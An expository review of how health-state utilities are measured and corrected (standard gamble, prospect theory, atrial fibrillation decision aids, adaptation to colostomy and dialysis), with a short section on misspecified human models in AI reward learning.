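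With the health state as the reference point, the cure is a gain of 1 − H and death is a loss of H. Write w⁺(p) for the weight a person gives to a chance *p* of a gain, and w⁻(1 − p) for the weight they give to the remaining chance of a loss. A person who is indifferent between the state and the gamble satisfies

w⁺(p) × (1 − H) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × H

and solving for H gives

H = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)]

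If people took probabilities at face value and λ were 1, this would reduce to the usual H = p. For the weights, the correction uses a formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated the probability-weighting parameter γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and the loss-aversion parameter λ at 2.25. If a patient answers 0.90 in a standard gamble, the weighted probabilities are about 0.71 for the gain, w⁺(0.90), and 0.17 for the loss, w⁻(0.10). The corrected utility is 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or about 0.65.

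That is a large change, and much of it comes from the choice of reference point. A respondent who compares everything with death sees only gains, and the formula becomes H = w⁺(p). One who compares everything with full health sees only losses, and it becomes H = 1 − w⁻(1 − p). With the same 1992 figures, the three versions give:

| Gamble answer | Reference point: the health state | Reference point: death | Reference point: full health |
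|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The main argument for treating the health state as the reference point is that it stays fixed while the interviewer varies the odds. Van Osch and colleagues add that immediate death is too remote from a healthy volunteer's situation to be a natural reference point. But they concede that little is known about how people settle on one, and Lipman and colleagues cite evidence that some respondents to the gamble use full health.

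Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested the correction on the answers of 48 people. They compared the usual gamble question, which asks for a probability, with one that fixes the probability and asks which guaranteed outcome would be just as good as the gamble. Under expected utility theory, the two questions should give the same utilities, but the first tends to give higher ones. The correction removed the discrepancy, even though its parameters came from other people's choices about money.

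### How the correction has fared since

The success did not carry over fully to a wider range of questions. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in the working paper that became *Resolving Inconsistencies*, had 65 economics students value two health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Three of the methods compared a certain outcome with a gamble, and the other two compared two gambles.

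One of the two-gamble questions offered students a 35% chance of living in the health state and a 65% chance of death. They said what chance *r* of full health, with death otherwise, would be equally good. Under expected utility theory, 0.35 × *H* = *r*, where *H* is the utility of the health state. For the milder state over 24 years, the median *r* was 0.17, so *H* is about 0.49. The median answer to the ordinary standard gamble for the same state was 0.68.

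The 1992 parameters reverse this gap instead of closing it. The 0.68 from the standard gamble falls to about 0.40, while the 0.49 from the other question rises to about 0.70 if the students took death as their reference point in that question. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues suggest that their students exaggerated small probabilities less than the 1992 parameters imply.

The tests compared ten pairs of methods for each state and duration, or sixty comparisons in all. Under expected utility theory with each year counting the same, 44 of the sixty differences were statistically significant. Prospect theory reduced this to 33 with the 1992 parameters, and to 15 with parameters fitted to the students' own answers. The last figure overstates how well the theory explains the answers, because the fit had four adjustable parameters to reconcile five answers. A simpler remedy may be to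 avoid the certain option, since the two methods that compared gambles with gambles gave similar results under expected utility theory without any correction.

Lipman and colleagues, by contrast, measured how each person valued years gained and lost, how loss-averse they were, and how much weight they gave to each of several probabilities. After they corrected both methods with these measurements, the gap between gamble and trade-off shrank to between 0.01 and 0.04 and was no longer significant. When they instead summarised each person's measurements with standard curves, including Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a gap of about 0.10 remained. Fitting a curve's parameters to each person therefore isn't enough if the curve has the wrong shape.

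The corrected utilities are hard to believe, however. The mildest state had a utility of 0.49 by the trade-off and 0.51 by the gamble, compared with 0.88 in the official Dutch value set. The correction explains only part of the difference, because the students' uncorrected trade-off answers were already well below the Dutch figure. But a utility of 0.51 implies that someone with slight problems walking and doing their usual activities should accept an operation with a 48% risk of death if it would otherwise cure them. The highest risk the same students had said they would accept was 25% on average. Lipman and colleagues call for more research into the low values. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) has since extended the approach to 150 members of the public and to states worse than death.

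### One theory for deciding, another for listening

The case for correcting people's answers starts from the claim that a doctor or health service needs a standard of good decision-making to work out which treatment is best. Bleichrodt holds that expected utility theory is still the leading standard. Its rivals, including prospect theory, mostly describe how people choose and don't claim to show how they should.

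To apply expected utility theory, analysts need people's utilities, which they can only get by asking questions or watching what people do. Interpreting the answers requires an accurate description of how people choose. If a respondent treats a 70% chance as 55%, a formula that assumes otherwise will give the wrong utility, even if the theory behind it is good advice. That error can lead to a recommendation that doesn't serve the patient. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker therefore argue that analysts should interpret the answers with prospect theory and make the decision with expected utility theory. They offer their formula for cases where analysts can't resolve the inconsistencies with the respondent in person.

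Methodologists on both sides of the dispute about standards seem to accept the move from asking people for their preferences to describing how they answer, because even a committed believer in expected utility theory has to admit that people violate it. But the correction can mislead when an analyst applies average parameters to a particular patient. Half of Lipman and colleagues' students had a loss-aversion parameter (λ) between 1.00 and 3.52. With the 1992 probability weights unchanged, a gamble answer of 0.90 corresponds to a utility of 0.81 at the lower end of that range and 0.54 at the upper end.

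Suppose an operation would cure the patient but carries a 25% risk of death, so its expected utility is 0.75. With the average correction, the patient's current state has a utility of 0.65, and the operation looks worthwhile. But if this patient's λ is 1, the state's utility is 0.81 and the operation is a mistake. The uncorrected answer of 0.90 was too high, but it would have led to the right decision. An average correction is easier to defend when the aim is to estimate an average, as in a value set for a whole population.

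A deeper objection is that the supposed error may be part of what the person wants. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the broader practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They think this assumes that inside each person is a perfectly rational agent whose psychology nobody has described.

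One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Loss aversion explains the difference, which is hard to justify, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clearer, such as a customer who pays more than necessary for identical electricity. A lower price is better whatever the customer thinks, but health states have no such external ranking. *On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) questions their criticisms, including the claims that these reconstructed preferences have no basis in psychology and that there is little evidence for them.

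The objection is much stronger against correcting for loss aversion than against correcting for scale compatibility or misjudged probabilities. The effect of scale compatibility depends on whether the interviewer asks for years or for a probability, and few patients would want their treatment to depend on that. Misjudging a 70% chance also looks like a mistake, at least if the patient would revise the answer after seeing the odds in another form. But a loss-averse patient may dread losing the life they have and may still endorse that feeling after careful thought, in which case dividing by λ removes something they care about.

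One way to find out is to tell the patient what the correction implies. The analyst could tell a patient whose gamble answer was 0.90 that the corrected utility of 0.65 would justify an operation with a 30% risk of death. If the patient understands the risk, thinks it over and still refuses any risk above 10%, the analyst has little reason to insist on 0.65.

### Wrong response models in reward learning

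A computer system that learns a reward function from people needs a response model too. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often, with random errors. With two options, it is the formula researchers use for discrete choice experiments, with rewards in place of scores. Random errors average out as data accumulate. But errors like loss aversion push answers in the same direction every time, so more data from the same kind of question only makes the system more confident in a wrong answer.

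*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated a robot inferring rewards from people with various known departures from rationality. When the robot had the right model of each departure, the departures sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, its inferences were much worse, and this effect was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality.

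In one case, a person is on a grid with one reward nearby and another further away. The person looks only a few steps ahead, sees the nearby reward and walks to it. A robot that models the person as Boltzmann-rational assumes they considered both rewards, so it infers that the distant one can't be much better, when it may be far better.

A system can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the product with flashy packaging because they couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both products fairly will infer that they like flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's feedback to be the worst they could have given for their true reward, and moves strongly towards the opposite of what they want. Other mistakes about the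 options do much less harm, so a designer who can't specify the options exactly may be able to choose one of those instead.

A nearly correct response model is good enough under some conditions but not others. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small biases in behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary picks the biases. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models of people reliably lead to better inferences. They checked these results in control tasks with simulated and human data.

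The two-option formula shows how a small bias can matter so much. If a person chooses A over B 50% of the time, the inferred difference in reward is 0, and at 51% it is 0.04. But going from 98% to 99% raises the inferred difference from 3.9 to 4.6, and the difference grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. Nearly unanimous choices therefore show clearly which option is better but give very little information about how much better, which a system needs to know when it weighs that option against a risk.

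In papers published in 2023 and 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which errors in its model of behaviour inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate. They concluded that even a very mild error in that model can lead to a very large error in the reward. The more hopeful result of Hong and colleagues is compatible with this because it holds only under its stated conditions.

Behaviour alone can't show which response model is right, because a different model combined with different values may predict the same choices. Health economists discovered their error only because they had asked the same people about the same health state in two ways. Designers of reward-learning systems can similarly check whether a reward function learned from comparisons also predicts the same people's ratings or their choices under risk. This check would miss an error that affects both kinds of answer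 equally, as loss aversion can in the gamble and the trade-off.

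## Whether measured utilities predict and improve treatment decisions

An error in a measured utility harms a patient only when it leads to the wrong treatment, so researchers need to look at decisions as well as answers to judge whether utilities are accurate enough to use. They can run four tests, and a method can pass any one of them but fail the next: whether a person gives the same answer twice, whether different methods agree, whether the answer predicts what the person chooses, and whether people are better off when their answers guide their treatment.

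Atrial fibrillation, the most common chronic disturbance of heart rhythm, makes a good test case. It raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants such as warfarin lower that risk but cause bleeding, and warfarin also requires regular blood tests. Aspirin is a weaker alternative. In Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, the interviewers used these figures for 100 patients over two years:

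| | Strokes | Severe bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 12 | 3 |
| Aspirin | 9 | 3.3 |
| Warfarin | 4 | 5 |

Compared with no treatment, warfarin prevents eight strokes and causes two severe bleeds. Most people would accept that, but many patients have a lower risk of stroke and so less to gain. For them, the choice depends more on how bad they think a stroke, a bleed and years of blood tests would be.

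### Consistent answers

A correlation of about 0.8 between people's answers a few weeks apart is fairly typical for the standard gamble and the time trade-off. This is high enough for comparing groups but leaves a lot of uncertainty about one patient. If utilities in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, a correlation of 0.8 means a person's two answers differ by about 0.1 on average. Devereaux and colleagues interviewed each person only once, but they cite several studies in which people's thresholds for taking treatment stayed stable.

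A patient's answers can be stable and still give the wrong utility. Someone who refuses any risk of death on principle will give a utility of 1.00 in every standard gamble, even for a painful state. The same person might give up one year in ten to be free of the pain, which makes the time trade-off utility 0.90. *A qualitative analysis of the lottery equivalents method* (2007) studied a method related to the standard gamble in 25 fairly well-educated people. For each of three health states, a substantial number refused to trade any chance of survival for better health.

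Different methods often give different results, as the gap of about 0.1 between the gamble and the time trade-off showed. They can also lead to different treatment advice. Devereaux and colleagues describe a study of patients with atrial fibrillation that compared the probability trade-off with decision analysis, which combines a patient's utilities with the risks to find the treatment with the higher expected utility. The two methods gave significantly different recommendations. When patients saw both results, over twice as many said they would rely on the trade-off as on the decision analysis.

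### From utilities to choices

Two methods can agree and still fail to predict what a patient will do. They may share a bias; for example, loss aversion biases both the gamble and the time trade-off. Or the utilities may be right but the analysis may omit something the patient cares about. Devereaux and colleagues cite a decision analysis in which virtually all patients who did not mind the inconvenience of treatment preferred warfarin, so a model that omitted inconvenience would have recommended it to nearly everyone. Patients' beliefs about their own risk also matter. Devereaux and colleagues cite another study in which patients who decided against warfarin did not see themselves as at risk of a stroke, although the interview had clearly shown them the risk.

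Protheroe and colleagues (2000), in *The impact of patients' preferences on the treatment of atrial fibrillation*, compared decision analyses with actual treatment. They randomly selected 260 patients aged 70 to 85 from eight general practices in Avon, England. Of the 195 who were eligible, 97 took part. The researchers put each participant's own utilities and risks into a decision tree, which favoured warfarin for 59 of them (61%), considerably fewer than guidelines would have treated. Agreement with the guidelines was at most 0.25 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

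Agreement with what doctors had prescribed was worse still:

| | Prescribed warfarin | Not prescribed warfarin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis favoured warfarin | 31 | 28 | 59 |
| Analysis did not favour warfarin | 17 | 21 | 38 |

(The paper's abstract describes the 38 as patients whose analysis favoured warfarin. This must be a slip, because 59 of the 97 were in that group.)

The prescription matched the analysis for 52 of the 97 patients, or 54%. If doctors had prescribed warfarin to the same number of patients at random, about 50% would have matched. The utilities therefore barely predicted who was taking warfarin. But this doesn't show that the utilities were wrong, because doctors may have prescribed without finding out what their patients wanted. To test prediction properly, researchers would explain the risks to patients, let them choose, and then compare their choices with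 their utilities.

Even that test could mislead if the patients had made the choice before. Devereaux and colleagues cite a study in which patients who had taken warfarin were more likely to choose it again, and suspect that people adjust their views to fit what they have done. So a utility that agrees with a past choice may result from that choice.

To avoid this problem, they interviewed 61 patients who were at high risk of atrial fibrillation but had never had it or taken warfarin, and 63 physicians who treated it. In one set of questions, warfarin always caused two extra severe bleeds per 100 patients over two years, and the interviewer varied the number of strokes it prevented. Patients wanted it to prevent at least 1.8 strokes on average, and physicians at least 2.5. If warfarin prevented only one stroke, 74% of patients would still take it, but only 38% of physicians would recommend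 it. In another set, warfarin always prevented eight strokes, and the interviewer varied the number of bleeds. Patients would accept 17.4 extra bleeds on average, and physicians 10.3.

These averages give a rough exchange rate between strokes and bleeds. Between the two sets of questions, the number of prevented strokes rose by 6.2 (from 1.8 to 8), and the number of extra bleeds patients would accept rose by 15.4 (from 2 to 17.4). Patients therefore considered one stroke about as bad as 2.5 severe bleeds. For physicians, the same calculation gives 1.5. The inconvenience of warfarin cancels out because it is the same in both sets. The patients' true figure is probably higher, since the interviewers stopped at 22 extra bleeds and 57% of patients accepted all 22.

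Some of the gap may come from differences in the interviews. One person interviewed all the patients and another interviewed all the physicians, and the patients' sessions were much longer. The patients had also never had a stroke or a severe bleed, and Tom Fahey points out in a commentary published with the study that people who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life.

The disagreement also matters less for some patients than for others. No physician in the study required warfarin to prevent more than six strokes per 100 patients, so at the risks in the table all of them should recommend it. When the risk is so low that warfarin would prevent only two strokes per 100 patients, the average patient would take it but the average physician would advise against it. *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2015) also reports wide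 variation in both groups and predicts that patients and physicians will often disagree in individual cases.

*Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) combined eight studies with 890 patients. At a 1% annual risk of stroke on aspirin, about half the patients would prefer warfarin, and at 2% about two thirds would. In six of the eight studies, fewer patients would take warfarin than guidelines recommended. These results seem to conflict with the enthusiasm for warfarin among Devereaux and colleagues' patients. Part of the reason may be that the method used to measure preferences can change how many people appear to want a drug. Devereaux and colleagues note that two decision analyses suggested less demand for warfarin than their own trade-off interviews did.

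### The DARTS II trial

Protheroe and colleagues called for a randomised trial of decision analysis. Researchers in Newcastle ran one, called DARTS II, with patients over 60 who had atrial fibrillation and had never had a stroke. Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, describe its three arms:

- In the "explicit" arm, a general practitioner (GP) used a computer program to show patients their own risks and take them through standard gambles about the relevant states of health. The program combined the answers with the risks in a Markov model, which follows an imaginary patient from one state of health to another over time. The GP and the patient then discussed the result.
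- In the "implicit" arm, patients got the same kind of personal risk information and a shared discussion, but no gamble and no analysis of their utilities.
- In the guidelines arm, the GP gave direct advice from paper guidelines that the researchers had derived from the same decision analysis.

Comparing the explicit and implicit arms would have shown whether measuring utilities adds anything to good information and a conversation. The main outcome was decisional conflict, a questionnaire score for how unsure, uninformed and unsupported a person feels about a decision. Each arm had a single GP, trained to work in conditions as close to ideal as possible. The patients' own doctors, not these GPs, made the final treatment decisions.

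Alongside the trial, Murtagh, Thomson and colleagues (*Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial*, 2007) observed consultations and interviewed patients, with 30 participants in all. They concluded that the standard gamble was confusing patients and was unlikely to produce valid data on their values. Because of this evidence, the researchers decided to stop the explicit arm in October 2003, according to the trial's public registry entry (ISRCTN, *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II*, 2002). The 30 participants came from the whole trial, and only a minority had faced the gamble. Kaner and colleagues filmed 29 of the first 31 consultations, and eight of those were in the explicit arm, so the evidence of confusion probably comes from about ten people at most.

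In the films, the median consultation lasted 44 minutes in the explicit arm, 31 in the implicit arm and 21 in the guidelines arm, compared with about ten minutes for an ordinary GP appointment. The gamble alone took between 28% and 51% of the consultation, most commonly 35%, or about 15 minutes of a 44-minute visit. The consultations did not get shorter as the GP gained experience.

The trial continued with the other two arms. Thomson, Eccles and colleagues (2007), in *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment*, report results for 109 patients. Those who used the implicit version scored 0.18 points lower on decisional conflict straight after the visit. This difference is small if the scale ran from 1 to 5, as was usual at the time. The data were also consistent with almost no effect.

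The effect on treatment was much larger. Among patients not already taking warfarin, 4 of 16 started it after using the decision aid, compared with 15 of 16 after direct advice. Thomson and colleagues warn that the aid reduced use of an effective treatment, which could affect patients' health.

If everyone who did not start warfarin took aspirin instead, and the risks were those used in Devereaux and colleagues' interviews, a difference of 69 percentage points in the share starting warfarin would mean about 3.4 more strokes and 1.2 fewer severe bleeds per 100 patients over two years. Few of the patients interviewed would have wanted that trade. But the DARTS II patients may have had a lower risk of stroke, and some may already have turned warfarin down. The 15 who started it after direct advice may have been deferring to the doctor. Since the trial had stopped measuring utilities, it could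 not show which group's choices fitted their values better.

### Was the gamble itself at fault?

Patients of the same age and region had managed standard gambles before. In *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes*, Robinson, Thomson and colleagues interviewed 69 people over 60 in north-east England, and 57 completed the task. The median utility was 0.675 for a mild stroke and 0 for a severe one, so at least half considered a severe stroke no better than death. *Responses to standard gambles* reports a study in which people thought aloud while answering gambles about stroke, heart disease and blood-pressure drugs. Most responses were well thought out, with complex trade-offs that ended at a real point of indifference.

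Both studies used research interviews that focused mainly on the gamble. In DARTS II, the GP had to fit it into a visit that also included a physical examination, an explanation of the risks and a decision about treatment. One GP delivered every gamble, so the trial also couldn't separate the effect of the question's difficulty from the effect of how that doctor explained it.

But poor delivery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The GP had training and knew the program, and the 25 people who struggled with the related lottery method were fairly well educated. Completing a gamble doesn't prove that someone has understood it, and Robinson and colleagues urged caution about using the values they measured for individual patients. The question is also unlike the real decision, because a patient considering warfarin has to imagine a treatment that no doctor offers, one that will either restore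 perfect health or kill them.

In the probability trade-off, patients answer questions about the actual drug, which may be why they preferred its advice. But it has not been shown to work in a ten-minute appointment either. Devereaux and colleagues' interviews with patients took 64 minutes on average, including consent and a test of mental function. The study also excluded people who failed a simple check of understanding, in which everyone should accept a drug that lowers the risk of both stroke and bleeding and refuse one that only raises the risk of bleeding.

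A fair comparison would randomise patients between the two kinds of question, use the same interviewers for both, and apply such a check before recording any answer. Until someone runs one, DARTS II is best read as showing that the standard gamble is a poor tool for a GP's consultation with older patients, though it may still be usable in a longer interview with a trained researcher.

### Decision aids that do not measure utilities

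Most decision aids are more like the implicit version. They are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options with their benefits and harms and help people think about what matters to them. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Compared with usual care, they found:

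| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Conflict from unclear personal values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | 1.2 points lower, not significant | 22 |

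The evidence on knowledge and decisional conflict is strong. The result for choices that match people's values is the closest to a test of prediction, but the reviewers had only moderate confidence in it. The measure also requires the choice to be informed, so better knowledge may account for part of the improvement. "Values" here means the features of the options that people say matter most to them. The result is encouraging for asking patients what matters, but it provides little evidence about whether a standard gamble would have predicted their choices.

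Since DARTS II, newer drugs called direct oral anticoagulants have become available alongside warfarin for treating atrial fibrillation. According to *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy*, all major guidelines strongly recommend anticoagulants for patients with risk factors for stroke. Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention*, tested decision aids under these conditions at six American medical centres. They randomised patients to see an aid before the visit or not, and clinicians to use another during it or not, which produced four groups. The analysis covered 1,117 patients.

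With both aids, patients answered 84% of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 75% under usual care. Decisional conflict fell by 6.3 points on a 100-point scale. Observers' scores for how much clinicians involved patients in the decision rose by 12 points, but only to about 44 out of 100. Visits took about the same time in each group, 20 to 22 minutes, so these aids were far easier to fit into a consultation than the gamble.

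They made no important difference to treatment or satisfaction. Clinicians reported prescribing one of the newer drugs to between 64% and 70% of patients in each group. This may be partly because 71% of the patients had already been taking an anticoagulant for more than 60 days, and even the usual-care group had little decisional conflict. Individual changes can also cancel out in group totals. If an aid leads ten people to start a drug and ten others to stop, the total stays the same. An earlier trial by Kunneman, Branda and colleagues (2020), *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, also found more shared decision-making without a significant change in treatment.

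Preferences should matter most for patients at borderline risk, for whom guidelines don't clearly recommend either option. Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention*, asked 673 people aged 45 to 64 to imagine being such a patient. One group read a text, another also saw a picture of the stroke risk, and a third saw the picture with a slider for weighing strokes against bleeds. Moving the slider moved a pointer towards or away from "start anticoagulation".

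The slider, which was designed to bring out people's values, had little effect on how clear they felt about those values or on their hypothetical choices. The share of people who said they were clear about which benefits and risks mattered most to them was 88% with text alone, 85% with the picture and 87% with the slider. On a scale from 0 (definitely refuse the drug) to 100 (definitely take it), the average was 51.4 with the picture and 51.9 with the slider. Answers were slightly less spread out with the slider than with the picture alone, whereas they should have been more spread out if the slider had helped people with different values reach different decisions. The design of the picture affected choices more than the slider did. The average was 55.4 when the picture showed the risk as rows of small figures and 48.8 when it showed a risk score on a gauge.

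### Are patients better off?

Measuring a patient's utilities may not help the patient, even if the utilities predict choices perfectly. The patient might have made the same choice without the measurement, or the choice might rest on a false belief about the drug, in which case a utility that predicts it reproduces the mistake. A utility can also fail to predict an uninformed choice and still point to a better one. Whether measuring utilities benefits patients therefore has to be tested separately, and there is very little evidence on this. *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* (Jordan, 2024), a summary of the Cochrane review, reports that none of the trials measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences, and that there was too little evidence about whether people kept to the treatment they had chosen.

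*Impact of a patient decision aid on care among patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* reports a trial that followed treatment for a year. After three months, the share of patients receiving appropriate treatment had improved by 12 percentage points more with a decision aid than without one, but the difference had disappeared by 12 months. Even a lasting effect on treatment would have been only indirect evidence of better health.

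The decision aids did not clearly reduce regret, and the data rule out an average reduction of more than about three points. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, the review's plain-language summary, presents this result as good news because the aids did no harm. Regret is also a poor measure of a decision's quality. A patient who chooses warfarin for good reasons may regret it after a severe bleed, while one who refuses it out of ignorance may have no regrets if they never have a stroke.

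The case for a health benefit therefore rests mainly on models. *Cost effectiveness of preference based antithrombotic therapy* compared warfarin for everyone with a strategy that gave each patient either warfarin or aspirin, whichever had the higher projected quality-adjusted survival. It projected that the preference-based strategy would do better over ten years for patients with at most one additional risk factor for stroke. But that strategy could not have done worse in the model, because it picks the drug that the model scores higher for each patient. The projection estimates how large the benefit would be if the utilities and risks were right, but it doesn't test whether they are.

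A trial could test whether measured utilities improve treatment decisions, but it might have to be very large. Many patients would get the same treatment with or without a measured utility, and those close to the threshold between two treatments lose little from getting the wrong one. If the average gain were 0.01 on the utility scale and the standard deviation were 0.2, researchers would need about 6,400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also need a separate measure of benefit. If they used the same measured utility to choose a patient's treatment and to score the outcome, any error in it would affect both and could make the wrong treatment look like the right one.

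## Preferences that change, and whose preferences to use

Surgeons removing a rectal cancer sometimes have to make a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. People who live with a colostomy tend to give it a higher utility than people who don't, so a patient may value it more a year after the operation than before it. An analyst needs to know why the two answers differ before deciding which should guide the treatment.

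### Four reasons why an answer changes

Suppose a patient rates life with a colostomy from 0 to 100. A simple model of the rating is

rating = a + b × V + e

V is how good the patient judges that life to be, *a* and *b* describe how they use the scale, and *e* is random error. If the rating rises from 50 to 70, the cause may be noise, a change in *e*. The patient may also have new information, for example that the bag rarely leaks, which corrects a mistake in V. Adaptation raises V too, but it does so by changing the patient, who develops routines and stops minding. The fourth possibility is response shift, a change in *a* or *b*: the patient thinks no better of the colostomy but now uses higher numbers. (Some researchers also count changes in values as response shift.)

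Two ratings can't separate these causes, but other data can:

| Cause | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat interviews a few days apart, while health and knowledge stay the same |
| New information | An experiment that gives the facts to a random half of people without the condition |
| Adaptation | Records of mood and utility that start before the illness |
| Response shift | Ratings of other, unchanging things on the same scale, or answers in years of life |

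A common shortcut is to ask patients to rate their earlier health again from memory. If someone rated it 50 at the time and now rates it 30, their standards may have shifted, but their memory may also be wrong. In *Breast cancer survivors` recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered their health at the start of the study as worse than they had reported at the time on seven of ten scales. Their average score for the ability to work and do daily tasks was 72 at the time and 41 from memory. Yet *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* found only small differences between remembered and original ratings in people having a hip or knee replaced.

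Patients' forecasts are similarly ambiguous. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, 44 patients with spinal cord injuries expected their health rating to rise by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose by 0.06. They may have been too hopeful, or they may have improved as expected and raised their standards.

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a better test. People with and without diabetes or emphysema rated one of these illnesses and 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. If the patients were just giving higher numbers in general, they would have rated the other circumstances higher too. They didn't, and they also ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the others. Response shift does occur, since older people seem to mean something different by "perfect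 health", but it can't explain the whole gap between patients' ratings and other people's.

### Living with a colostomy, and having had one

Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990), in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, compared how five groups valued a colostomy: rectal cancer patients who had one, rectal cancer patients treated with radiotherapy who did not, doctors who treated the disease, and two groups of healthy people. They used the standard gamble, a rating scale and a questionnaire about treatment choices. In general, the patients with a colostomy and the doctors gave it significantly higher utilities than the patients without one did. The differences were large enough to affect a simplified choice between surgery and radiotherapy.

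Most of the doctors had presumably never had a colostomy, so the high utilities they gave can't come from having adapted to one. Knowing how patients cope may be enough to raise the utility someone assigns. But these doctors also recommended the operation, and the patients had agreed to it, so both groups had a reason to think well of the result.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had their colostomy reversed, and 567 members of the public. In a time trade-off, the former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower utility than current patients did, and about the same utility as the public did. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* reports a difference of 0.20 between former and current patients. This suggests that experience does not simply correct people's mistakes,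 since former patients should then agree with current ones.

Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients don't remember how they felt, and instead apply a theory about how a colostomy must have affected them. These patients may also have lost their adaptation when the colostomy was reversed. Some may have sought the reversal because they coped badly, in which case the two groups differed from the start. Interviews with the same people before, during and after a temporary colostomy would help separate these explanations.

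The size of the gap between patient and public values varies with the illness. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, patients gave severe bowel disease an average utility of 0.73 and the public gave it 0.65, but for mild disease the averages were 0.87 and 0.88. An analyst therefore can't convert public values into patient values by adding a constant.

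### Mood recovers more than utility

Haemodialysis uses a machine to filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually for about three hours, three times a week. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave 49 haemodialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people handheld computers that beeped at random moments for a week. At each beep, participants recorded their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

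| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood over the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood they imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood they imagined if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The difference in actual mood was not significant, and the data make a gap of more than about 0.3 unlikely. The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by far more than that. The patients mistakenly thought that good health would have made them much happier than the healthy people were.

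Riis and colleagues had no records from before the illness, so they inferred adaptation by comparing groups. Only 35% of the eligible patients took part, although those who declined reported a similar mood on a short questionnaire. Patients might also use "very pleasant" for milder feelings than healthy people do. Riis and colleagues doubt this, because the gap between patients' and other people's ratings had persisted in studies with better-defined scales.

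Patients whose moods are normal may still mind being ill. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients, whose moods were much like other people's, would give up a median of 18 months of life out of 120 to have normal bowels, which implies a utility of 0.85. Many dialysis patients would give up over half of their remaining years for working kidneys. Loewenstein and Ubel distinguish experience utility (how people feel from moment to moment) from decision utility (what they would give up to change their situation). People may value independence or the ability to travel even on days when lacking it doesn't make them sad.

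They also describe an experiment that tried to correct people's forecasts. Participants thought about good and bad events in their own lives and how their feelings had faded. In an earlier study, this exercise had raised people's ratings of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg, but here it had no significant effect on standard gamble or time trade-off answers for any of the four conditions tested. Failure to foresee adaptation therefore seems to explain the ratings better than it explains what people would sacrifice.

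### Current, later or public values

Using the patient's current utility respects the person who has to consent, but that person may be badly wrong about the future. For example, someone who overestimates the misery of a colostomy may refuse an operation that would help them. Using the utility the patient is expected to have later draws on the experience of people who have lived with the result, but the patient hasn't become that later person yet and may not want to.

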